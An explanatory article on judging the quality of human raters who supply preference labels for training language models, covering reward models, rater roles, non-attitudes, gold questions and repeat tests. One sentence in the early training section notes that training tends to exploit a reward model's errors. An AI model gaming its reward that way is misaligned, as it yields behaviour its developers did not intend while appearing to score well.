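# Telling informed raters from noisy and strategic ones without ground truth

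## Human feedback in training, and why its quality is hard to check

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first on huge amounts of text and then on human judgments of what the models write. The people who give those judgments are raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowd workers), and one rater's judgment of one item is a label. Many raters are paid contractors, while others are users who click a thumbs-up.

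For some tasks a developer doesn't need human labels, because a program can check whether code runs or a sum is correct. No program can check the quality of a condolence letter or an engaging story in the same way. For these tasks the developer has labels but no ground truth, meaning an answer known to be correct without relying on the raters. The developer must work out, mostly from the labels themselves, which raters know something, which are guessing and which have an agenda. Dealers in financial markets have a similar problem when they try to infer from orders which customers know more than they do. In both cases, the people being assessed can change their behavior once they learn how the assessment works.

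### From a comparison to a trained model

Raters usually give feedback through preference comparisons, in which they read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this format is used because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The better response may still be incorrect.

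The developer then fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score for a given response to a given prompt. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the two responses have scores r1 and r2, then

P(first response preferred) = 1/(1+exp(-(r1-r2)))

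If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the first should win 73% of the time. The same is true for scores of 12 and 11, since only the gap matters. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. In the 73% case, a label for the first response widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a label for the second narrows it in proportion to 0.73. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore has almost three times the effect of one that confirms them, which is a problem when the rater made a mistake rather than noticed something.

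Next, the main model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty is there partly because the reward model is imperfect and training tends to exploit its errors. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and uses the comparisons to adjust the main model directly. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but a response's score is now a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the main model to its probability under the starting model.

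The formula has no term for who gave the label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. Real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and according to the survey, ignoring these differences can bias the fitted scores.

### Three raters and one medical question

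A man who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. One short response warns that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys, and suggests paracetamol and talking to a pharmacist. Another response is longer, friendlier and neatly laid out, and says ibuprofen is nothing to worry about.

A physician who knows the interaction reads both responses and picks the cautious one. The physician is an informed rater, whose labels carry information about the right answer because of knowledge and effort. A generalist near the end of a long shift, who has never heard of lisinopril, picks the friendly response because it looks thorough, but might have chosen differently on another evening. The generalist is a noisy rater, whose labels are partly or wholly random. A third rater believes that drug companies hide the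 harms of painkillers and wants chatbots to warn people off them, so this rater picks whichever response is more negative about medication, whatever its merits. This is a strategic rater, who chooses labels to gain pay, weight or influence over the model.

On this item the campaigner and the physician give the same label, and the generalist would have given it about half the time by chance. The differences between the three raters show up only over many items, for instance when the next patient asks whether to stop the statin prescribed after a heart attack.

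Raters can give noisy feedback even when they are trying to be careful. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public guessed whether a medical response came from a doctor or an AI model, and were right about half the time, even when the AI responses were often inaccurate. Identifying the source is not quite the same as noticing errors, but participants also rated the inaccurate responses about as valid as the doctors'. A conscientious lay rater would presumably do no better in a preference comparison.

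Fatigue is just as common. A 2026 feature by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a former journalist given the pseudonym Katya. Mercor, a company that sells training data, hired her for a project that stopped after two days. When it offered her another, judging chatbot conversations, the introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. A developer would want to know whether her last labels that night were as good as her first.

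Strategic raters may not care about the content. Someone paid per item can paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news outlet 404 Media on the people who rate chats for OpenAI, under a headline saying that they cheated with AI. A rater can also be both strategic and noisy, for example by clicking at random to finish more paid items.

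In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who saves effort as judging each item carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise flipping a coin. They contrast this with Hao and Duan's (2024) model, in which raters deliberately misreport to sway the combined result.

Noisy and strategic raters do different damage. Suppose careful raters would prefer the cautious response 73% of the time, a score gap of 1. If a tenth of the raters flip coins instead, the share falls to 71% and the fitted gap to 0.89. If the same tenth always vote against the cautious response, the share falls to 66% and the gap to 0.65, about three times as large a reduction. Given enough labels, coin-flippers shrink gaps without reversing them. But a tenth who always vote against the better response can reverse the order on any item where careful raters favor that response less than about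 56% of the time, and such close calls are common in preference data.

### What a pipeline can observe

For each label, a training pipeline can log which rater gave it, what the rater chose, how long the choice took and who else labeled the same item. Some pipelines collect more, such as a written reason or a record from monitoring software like the kind Katya had to install. All of this is ambiguous evidence about the right answer, the rater's effort and the rater's motive, none of which the pipeline can record directly. For example, a ten-second answer to the ibuprofen question could come from a physician who is familiar with the interaction or from someone who has stopped reading.

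Overlap, the share of items labeled by more than one rater, looks more promising, but when two raters disagree, the log doesn't show which of them is right. In HealthBench, an OpenAI dataset, physicians mark whether a chatbot's response to a health conversation meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these labels, from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The median case had two raters, and the raters disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

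A few bad raters did not account for the disagreements either. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in labels and the criterion 15.8%, while most of the rest was specific to the particular case. Removing the labels of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. However, the 2.4% measures differences in how lenient physicians are, so a physician who ticked boxes at random but passed responses at the usual rate would add little to it.

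### Why the finished model cannot grade a rater

The overall quality of raters' labels shows up in the performance of the model trained on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite experiments on summarization and dialogue in which noisier preference labels went with worse models, and estimates that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20%. For judging a single rater, though, they call the trained model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy".

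Developers pool feedback from many raters, which makes any one rater's effect on a model hard to measure. HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 40,476 comparisons labeled by more than 6,400 raters. At three to five labels per comparison, the average rater supplied between 19 and 32 labels out of at least 120,000. Developers often also mix such data with AI-generated data. To isolate one rater's effect, NVIDIA would have to train again without that rater's labels and compare the two models, and doing this for every rater would take thousands of training runs. The difference made by two dozen labels would almost certainly be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs.

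The delay matters because the rater keeps working in the meantime. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five, but by then a careless rater may have labeled thousands more items, or left. The results are scores on dozens of separate tests, some up and some down, with no obvious way to divide the credit among the raters.

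### How developers choose and check raters

If developers cannot judge raters by results, they have to rely on how they select raters and check their work along the way. They publish little about either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage covers fair pay and safe workplaces but gives no criteria for selecting raters or checking their labels. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from a Stanford University center (CRFM) that scores developers on disclosure, covered the previous Claude 4 models. It gave Anthropic zero for disclosing the sources of its human-made data and zero for disclosing its instructions to raters. Anthropic had called further details about the sources proprietary.

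Users also act as raters, but nobody vets them. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, chats may enter training when a user presses a thumbs or feedback button. That feedback may come from a physician or from someone who simply disliked a correct answer.

OpenAI has published more about health. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company has worked with more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 model responses. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics (written lists of what a good answer must contain) and other evaluation criteria. Selecting raters by credential makes ignorance much less likely, but a medical degree is weaker evidence that a physician will rate carefully when tired.

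Intermediaries do much of the screening. Mercor, whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. Katya passed an interview with an AI system and agreed to a background check, and other reviewers later checked her project's output. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". The labor pool has also changed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who rate in their off-hours. Many of them are better qualified than the early crowd workers were, though some are surely tired.

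The detailed accounts of how raters are selected come from open projects. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sketches the history. The first general-purpose preference datasets, from Anthropic in 2022 and the volunteer project Open Assistant in 2023, relied on crowd workers or volunteers, with limited quality control. Some later projects replaced the raters with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and so inherited its errors and its bias toward its own writing. NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset kept human raters but required them to pass a training course and trial assignments.

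For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA bought labels through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Science raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed work experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. Raters gave a one- or two-sentence reason for every choice and could search the web but not use a language model. The Polish project *PLLuM* (2025) first tested raters on 100 samples with trusted answers, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough could start live annotation. Only specially trained raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, handled controversial and toxic prompts.

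Even with this much care, ratings differed by vendor. On HelpSteer3's scale from "much better" to "slightly better", Scale AI's raters mostly expressed strong preferences, while Translated's clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was differences in vendor training or easier prompts in the multilingual part.

After collection, NVIDIA kept the three labels on each comparison that agreed most with one another and discarded the rest. If those three were still far apart, it dropped the comparison. The remaining labels have very high agreement (0.89, where 1 is perfect), though keeping the most similar labels would raise that figure whoever the raters were. The rule works well when the dissenting rater is careless, but if three generalists had liked the friendly ibuprofen answer and one physician had not, it would have discarded the physician's label.

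## Deciding whether a task has informed raters at all

When a filter discards a physician's label on a medical question because three generalists outvoted it, the training data loses a fact. If the same four people compare two condolence letters and only the physician prefers the more restrained one, the filter discards that label too, but the data loses no fact because the physician knows nothing about the letters that the others don't.

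Raters can be informed only if their labels are evidence about something beyond their own taste, such as whether two drugs interact, whether a program works, or what most users want. If the labels reflect only taste, a developer can still compute a reliability score, but it will only measure how closely a rater's taste matches other people's. The developer has to decide what the labels are about before scoring anyone.

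Much of the disagreement in preference data is not error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two open preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 (a predecessor of HelpSteer3). Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

### Three jobs a rater can have

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They can extend the developer's own judgment, provide evidence or exercise authority. What counts as a bad rater depends on the role.

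A rater who extends the developer's judgment labels items the developer has no time to look at. The right label is the one the developer would have given, so being informed in this role means knowing what the developer wants. Raters who depart from that label are bad raters, and the developer can down-weight or remove them. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". When selecting raters, they marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers' labels less than 75% of the time.

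A rater who provides evidence tells the developer something it doesn't already know, such as whether a chatbot gave the right medication dose. A bad rater in this role is ignorant or careless, and their labels should count for less because they reveal less. Disagreeing with the developer is not a fault in itself, since the developer may be wrong.

Raters can also provide evidence of what a community thinks, for example whether people find the swear words in a popular song offensive. Here the raters are like poll respondents. If they split 60–40, that split is the finding, and down-weighting the minority would falsify it. The developer can still drop raters who clicked at random, or reweight groups to match the population.

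Raters with authority decide the matter. Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature" and would use them for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Their authority comes from being a random or representative sample of the public, and from the developer's agreement to follow their decision. A bad rater would be someone who votes twice or uses a script to vote. Giving people's votes less weight because they dissent would undermine the group's only claim to authority.

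Developers often leave raters' role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that this instruction doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Two careful raters could therefore apply different standards, and their disagreement would look like unreliability.

### Raters with no opinion to report

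All three roles assume the rater has a judgment to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't have one. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that had little relation to each other. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes carry no information about what the rater values. Constructed preferences, in the middle, carry some information; people form them on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across wordings. Some labels fall outside the spectrum because the task itself went wrong, for instance when a rater misread the scale. They would exclude or down-weight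 non-attitudes, treat constructed preferences with caution and repair faulty tasks.

One proposal for telling these apart is to check whether a rater answers consistently when the same item is repeated later, when its wording changes, when the two responses swap places, and when different items involve the same value. None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative.

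They tried the approach on two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater had scored exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot that had answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task failures and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In one of the constructed preferences, a rater gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

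These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because they were selected for their conflicting scores. The paper also reports rates of inconsistency, but for pairs in which only the prompts had to be similar. Of 136 conflicting PRISM pairs, 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed and may have deserved different scores.

PluriHarms compared raters' scores on prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This is a more direct demonstration, though it rests on three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent.

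The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but its appendix supports smaller effects. Five raters were repeatedly drawn for each prompt, and their majority verdict was taken. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that.

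Even the smaller effects matter, because the more consistent raters were stricter about harm, so a developer who filters for consistency would also be choosing a more cautious model. The filter might also remove the wrong people. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random sets of that rater's scores, so someone who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

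### What a single-truth model does to real disagreement

Other raters have stable opinions that differ. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested what happens to their labels under the Dawid-Skene model, a 1979 method that uses only the labels to estimate each item's true answer and each rater's error rates together. The test used DICES, a safety dataset in which panels of raters label chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. One part has 350 conversations with more than 100 raters each, and the other has 990 with at least 58 each.

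The model assumes that every conversation has one true label. It assigned a label with more than 99% confidence to 98% of conversations in the smaller set and 92% in the larger, which erased most of the information about how people had split. With ten labels per conversation in the smaller set, the raw shares of safe and unsafe labels were about 13 times closer to the full panel's split than the model's output was, on a standard measure of distance between distributions.

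According to the fitted model, raters correctly labeled unsafe conversations 78–83% of the time but safe ones only 50–61% of the time, which is close to chance. Kohli interprets this as the model counting legitimate "safe" votes as incompetence.

Suppose each of 100 raters correctly labels 80% of unsafe conversations and 55% of safe ones, and a conversation is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone votes. If 70 raters say "unsafe", the model's odds that the conversation is unsafe are about 20,000 to 1. If 60 say "unsafe", the odds are nearly 400 to 1 that it is safe, against the majority. The odds are so extreme because the model treats the labels as 100 independent observations, even though people who share a set of values will tend to vote together.

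Kohli concedes that the comparison treats the panel's split as the target. If each conversation has one right answer, the model may be closer to it than the split is. The test shows how the model changes disagreement but not whether the disagreement was legitimate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a separate model to each rater in the smaller DICES set and found systematic differences in safety priorities between demographic groups, which suggests that some of the disagreement was legitimate.

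### A test for an item type

For any type of item, a developer can ask whether disagreement would shrink if raters had the same facts and more time, or whether it follows groups and values. To find out, the developer can give a sample of items on which raters split to new raters, who get the relevant facts, have no time limit and don't see one another's answers. If the split narrows, the original raters lacked knowledge or effort, and a reliability score would be meaningful. If it persists and the same people take the same side on related items, they probably hold different values or apply different thresholds. If people switch sides when asked again, many of them may have no settled opinion.

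Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical counterpart. They write a label as the sum of four parts:

label = true value + item difficulty + rater's lasting tendency + momentary noise

The paper then extends the model to let the true value differ between raters, and provides a diagnostic for which version fits a task better. More facts and time should reduce the momentary noise, some of the difficulty and any part of a rater's tendency that comes from ignorance, but they wouldn't remove a difference in true values.

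The part of the test that looks for group patterns can miss real differences in values, because people in the same demographic group can hold different ones. The absence of a group pattern therefore doesn't prove error. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. But these and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% once Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Much of the variation came from the prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

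Asking raters for reasons can help show whether they are informed. In the HateXplain dataset, three raters label each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlight the words that justify their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines posts on which raters split between "hateful" and "offensive". In 73% of the pairs who disagreed, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Raters who had skimmed the post would be unlikely to do that. The raters who disagreed seem to have noticed the same thing but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places, though three raters per post are too few to tell whether the cause is culture or personal quirks.

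Raters compare two functions for finding the median of a list and judge which is correct. One always returns a single element, so for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it gives 3 instead of 2.5. Some raters miss the bug but would change their minds if they saw the output. The task therefore has informed raters, and a developer can reasonably down-weight people who keep missing bugs. If the question were which code is better overall, some disagreement about naming and brevity would remain.

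A generalist who learns that ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril will probably stop preferring the response that says the combination is nothing to worry about. Physicians also disagree more when facts are missing. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of HealthBench cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none.

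A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by stating the patient's age, kidney function and planned dose. Some disagreement would remain, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Chance may account for part of the rest. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with borderline abnormalities agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Physicians can also agree on the facts but differ over how much risk is acceptable for relief from back pain. Reliability scoring suits the question of whether the drugs interact, but not the question of how much risk is acceptable.

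A tone item might pair an effusive condolence letter with a restrained one. More time would not settle which is better, and preferences may well follow culture or age. Whether any rater is informed depends on what the developer asks. If the developer tells raters to apply a house style, they can get it wrong, and Coyne would generally let developers decide matters of style. If the question is what bereaved readers would prefer, the labels are evidence about a population, and the developer needs the whole spread of answers. If the question is only which letter the rater likes, no rater counts as informed, though some may still be careless.

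### The risk to minority views

Reliability scoring can suppress minority views. Many methods give raters credit for agreeing with other raters, so a small group with a different outlook gets low scores, and its labels count for less on every later item. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for failing to take minority preferences into account when ethics requires it. One cause is that developers remove outliers or average them away in tasks where the raters should represent a population.

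One reply is to score reliability only on the factual parts of a task. Coyne recommends splitting rating into separate dimensions, each with its own way of choosing raters and combining their labels. For the ibuprofen item, raters could say whether each response describes the interaction correctly and, separately, whether its tone suits a worried patient. The developer would weight the answers about the interaction by reliability, but not the answers about tone. This takes more work, and someone still has to decide how to weigh correctness against tone in the final score. The dimensions also have to be separated before labels are collected, because a single overall preference doesn't show which part of the response the rater was judging.

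The reply is good, but it doesn't fully protect minorities, because they can also be right about facts that the majority gets wrong. Members of a targeted group may recognize a coded insult that most raters take for an innocent phrase. If the developer measures reliability by agreement, their ratings count for less on the question they know most about. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the communities that the content concerns, but warn that the work exposes them to abuse aimed at people like them. Recruiting these raters helps only if the developer doesn't then discount their ratings because they are outnumbered.

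Another approach, *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), keeps reliability scores but allows each group its own true answer. It assumes that a rater who is trying gives their group's answer, while one who isn't trying picks a label without regard to it. The model treats dissent shared by most of a group as a view, and a single member's departure from the rest of the group as noise. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model with one true answer per item.

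The simulated raters behaved just as the model assumes. They belonged to two known groups, and raters in the same group always agreed when they were trying. A real developer would have to choose the groups, and a rater who honestly disagreed with their group would still look careless.

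## Testing one rater at a time with gold questions and repeated items

A developer who doesn't want to penalize raters for disagreeing with their peers can test each rater separately. The developer can compare some of the rater's labels with trusted answers (gold questions) or check whether the rater gives the same answer to the same item twice (repeated items). Both tests detect carelessness better than ignorance, and both can require more labels than a rater ever produces.

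### The two procedures

For the first test, the developer draws a random sample of the rater's items, has an expert label them independently, and counts how often the two agree. The developer can instead mix gold questions, which already have trusted answers, into the ordinary items. This requires less expert labeling, because the same expert answers can be used to test every rater.

For the repeat test, the developer shows the rater some earlier items again, hides the first choice, and counts how often the two labels match. It helps to swap the positions of the two responses the second time, because otherwise a rater who always clicks the left one would match every time.

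*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference-data project in which 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. The project mostly responded to problems by giving raters more guidance, but it also removed more than 350 raters who had failed several quality or performance checks.

### How often careful raters agree

Let η be the probability that a rater in the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues judges an item carefully instead of flipping a coin. Suppose a careful rater would pick the first response with probability p, and the expert with probability q. The actual rater picks it with probability 1/2 + η(p - 1/2). Adding the chance that rater and expert both pick the first response to the chance that both pick the second gives

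P(rater agrees with expert) = (1+cη)/2, where c = 4(p - 1/2)(q - 1/2)

Averaged over many items, c is near 1 when the items are clear-cut and careful raters side with the expert, near 0 when the items are close calls, and negative when careful raters and the expert tend to prefer opposite responses.

In the repeat test, a coin-flipper matches their earlier label half the time. A careful rater matches it with probability 1 - δ/2, as if they guessed on a fraction δ of the repeats. Combining the two cases gives

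P(rater agrees with own earlier label) = (1+η(1-δ))/2

The formula for repeated items is the same as the one for expert-checked items except that 1-δ replaces c, so a repeated item is more informative when 1-δ is larger than c. The repeated-item formula assumes that a rater is careful on both showings of an item or on neither. If care varied independently between showings, η² would replace η, and a developer who kept using the unchanged formula would estimate 0.64 for a rater whose true η was 0.8.

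Neither test measures η separately from c. A rater who agrees with the expert 62% of the time could have η = 0.8 and c = 0.3, or could be careful on every item (η = 1) but have tastes slightly further from the expert's (c = 0.24). To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a separate estimate of c, for instance from raters already known to be careful.

### How many items it takes

Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a rater who is always careful (η=1) from one who is careful on 80% of items (η=0.8), with a 5% chance of error each way. If a and b are the agreement rates of the two raters, the number of items needed is roughly

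n = [1.645 × (√(a(1-a)) + √(b(1-b))) / (a-b)]²

For an expert check with c=0.3, the rates are 65% and 62%, and the developer needs about 2,800 items. For a repeat test with δ=0.1, the rates are 95% and 86%, and the developer needs only about 110 repeated items. Most of the difference comes from the gap between the rates, which is three times as wide in the repeat test and so cuts the required number by a factor of nine.

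Liu, Wang and colleagues imagine a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week. To check 2,800 labels, an expert would have to go through nearly three weeks of the rater's output, and could have labeled the items directly instead. The 110 repeats would add 11% to one week of the rater's work. The average HelpSteer3 rater labeled far too few items for either test.

The paper also calculates a lower bound on the total error of any test after a given number of labels, even for a tester who knows exactly how the population splits on every item. The bound falls to a reasonable level after 100 to 500 labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and after far fewer on Skywork, a curated dataset in which one response is usually clearly better. The splits are estimates from reward models or from ratings, which for UltraFeedback came from GPT-4.

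These numbers are much lower than 2,800 because the bound is optimistic. Suppose that on every item, 77% of careful raters prefer the same response, and that the expert is a typical careful rater, which makes c about 0.3. Under the bound, a total error of 10% is then possible after about 200 labels. But a developer who knew which response the majority preferred would need about 680 labels to reach that error with the best possible test. The number rises to 2,800 when the developer has only one expert's label per item, because the expert sides with the minority 23% of the time.

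### Realistic values for c and δ

A c of 0.3 is plausible for ordinary preference data. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and raters on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which implies that cη is 0.26. Wu's own 50 participants agreed with the dataset's labels, which came from other raters rather than experts, only 56.1% of the time, for a cη of 0.12. If an expert check had a c that low, telling the two raters in the example apart would take about 18,000 items.

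The value of 0.1 for δ may be much too low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If they were careful throughout, δ was 0.64, and with that value the repeat test in the example would need about 1,900 items instead of 110. The sample is small, and the calculation somewhat overstates δ because a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. But even 78% agreement, near the top of the plausible range, would put δ above 0.4.

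Participants who had called a response "much better" stuck with that judgment 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Liu, Wang and colleagues say the repeat test has the advantage that its performance doesn't depend on how evenly opinion is split. If δ rises on close calls, as these figures suggest, that advantage is smaller than it seems.

Some tasks produce steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters gave pairs of responses form, meaning and overall scores on a five-point scale. When they rescored the same pairs after a long delay and in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. A developer therefore has to measure δ for each type of task, using raters known to be careful.

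Low self-agreement also doesn't prove laziness. In Wu's experiment, participants chose between two responses and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some justified the response they had rejected. Their explanations were indistinguishable in length and timing from those on ordinary trials, so requiring a written reason, as many projects do, may not reveal whether a rater had a settled preference.

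### Choosing gold questions

A developer needs far fewer expert checks if they choose items with a high c. At c=0.9, the example needs about 110 items, the same as the repeat test with δ=0.1. At c=1, a careful rater never gets an item wrong, while a rater with η=0.8 has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 right in a row.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be highly certain, because when opinion is evenly split, a thoughtful label looks like a random one. The question should also look like the ordinary items, so that raters can't recognize it and make an effort only on the gold questions.

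Liu, Cai and colleagues propose using a reward model to find candidate gold questions, by keeping the comparisons where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove bad candidates. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions. They tried the Skywork reward model on six datasets, looking at the tenth of items where it was most confident. In most of the datasets, it matched the existing labels on more than 90% of those items.

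They then tested gold questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants. Each rater saw nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and picked the safer response in each. Seven were ordinary items with fairly clear answers, and the other two decided whether the rater got a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 raters, these two were unmarked gold questions on which a reward model's confidence was above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and specified which response to select.

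| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary items, raters who passed both checks | Accuracy on ordinary items, raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that unmarked gold questions are better at identifying good raters. The evidence is weak, since a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance with 45 raters per group and seven ordinary items each. One of the instructed checks was also flawed. Its prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and the version printed in the paper tells raters to select the response that explains how. A rater who followed the main instruction and picked the safer response would have failed the check.

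Even the raters who missed a gold question correctly answered 81% of the ordinary items. With only two gold questions, one slip is enough to fail, so a developer who removed everyone who failed would lose many correct labels.

### Effort and knowledge

Those gold questions required no expertise. In one, a user asked for an efficient way to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. One response suggested hiring licensed contractors, and the other advised leaving the animals alone and protecting their habitats. Anyone who reads both can tell which is safer, so a correct answer is evidence of attention but not of expertise.

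Using a reward model to select gold questions can make this problem worse. If most earlier raters preferred the friendly response about ibuprofen and lisinopril, the model may assign it a high probability of being better. The comparison could then become a gold question on which the physician is marked wrong and the generalist right. An expert reviewer should catch the error, but only if they know about the interaction.

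The repeat test also misses consistent ignorance. A generalist who sincerely believes the combination is harmless will pick the friendly response both times, and so will someone who always chooses the longer response. A rater who pastes each item into a chatbot may do better on the test than an honest one. For *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 annotated the same 50 research papers twice. The model's judgments of the papers' sections were more repeatable than the people's, but the paper warns that a model can be this consistent while repeating the same bias.

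Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish whether a measurement can be repeated from whether it is correct. Repeatability may still be slight evidence of a rater's knowledge. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and four undergraduates graded the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor was the most self-consistent, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The plausible range for the least consistent student's score was 0.46 to 0.68. With one instructor, this is only a hint that people who know what to look for may grade more consistently.

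An expert check can detect ignorance but doesn't distinguish it from carelessness. Suppose careful generalists pick the cautious ibuprofen response 20% of the time and physicians pick it 95% of the time. Then c is -0.54. A generalist who is careful on every such item agrees with the physician 23% of the time, while one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, so generalists who try harder score worse on these items. A developer who assumed that c was positive would conclude that the most careful generalists were the least careful.

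### Gold questions that test expertise

To test for knowledge, a developer needs questions that experts get right and attentive non-experts often get wrong. For medicine, the developer could write comparisons with enough detail about the patient, have several physicians answer independently, and keep the ones where the physicians agree and can cite supporting evidence. The developer would then try these questions on generalists known to be careful and drop any that most of them answer correctly.

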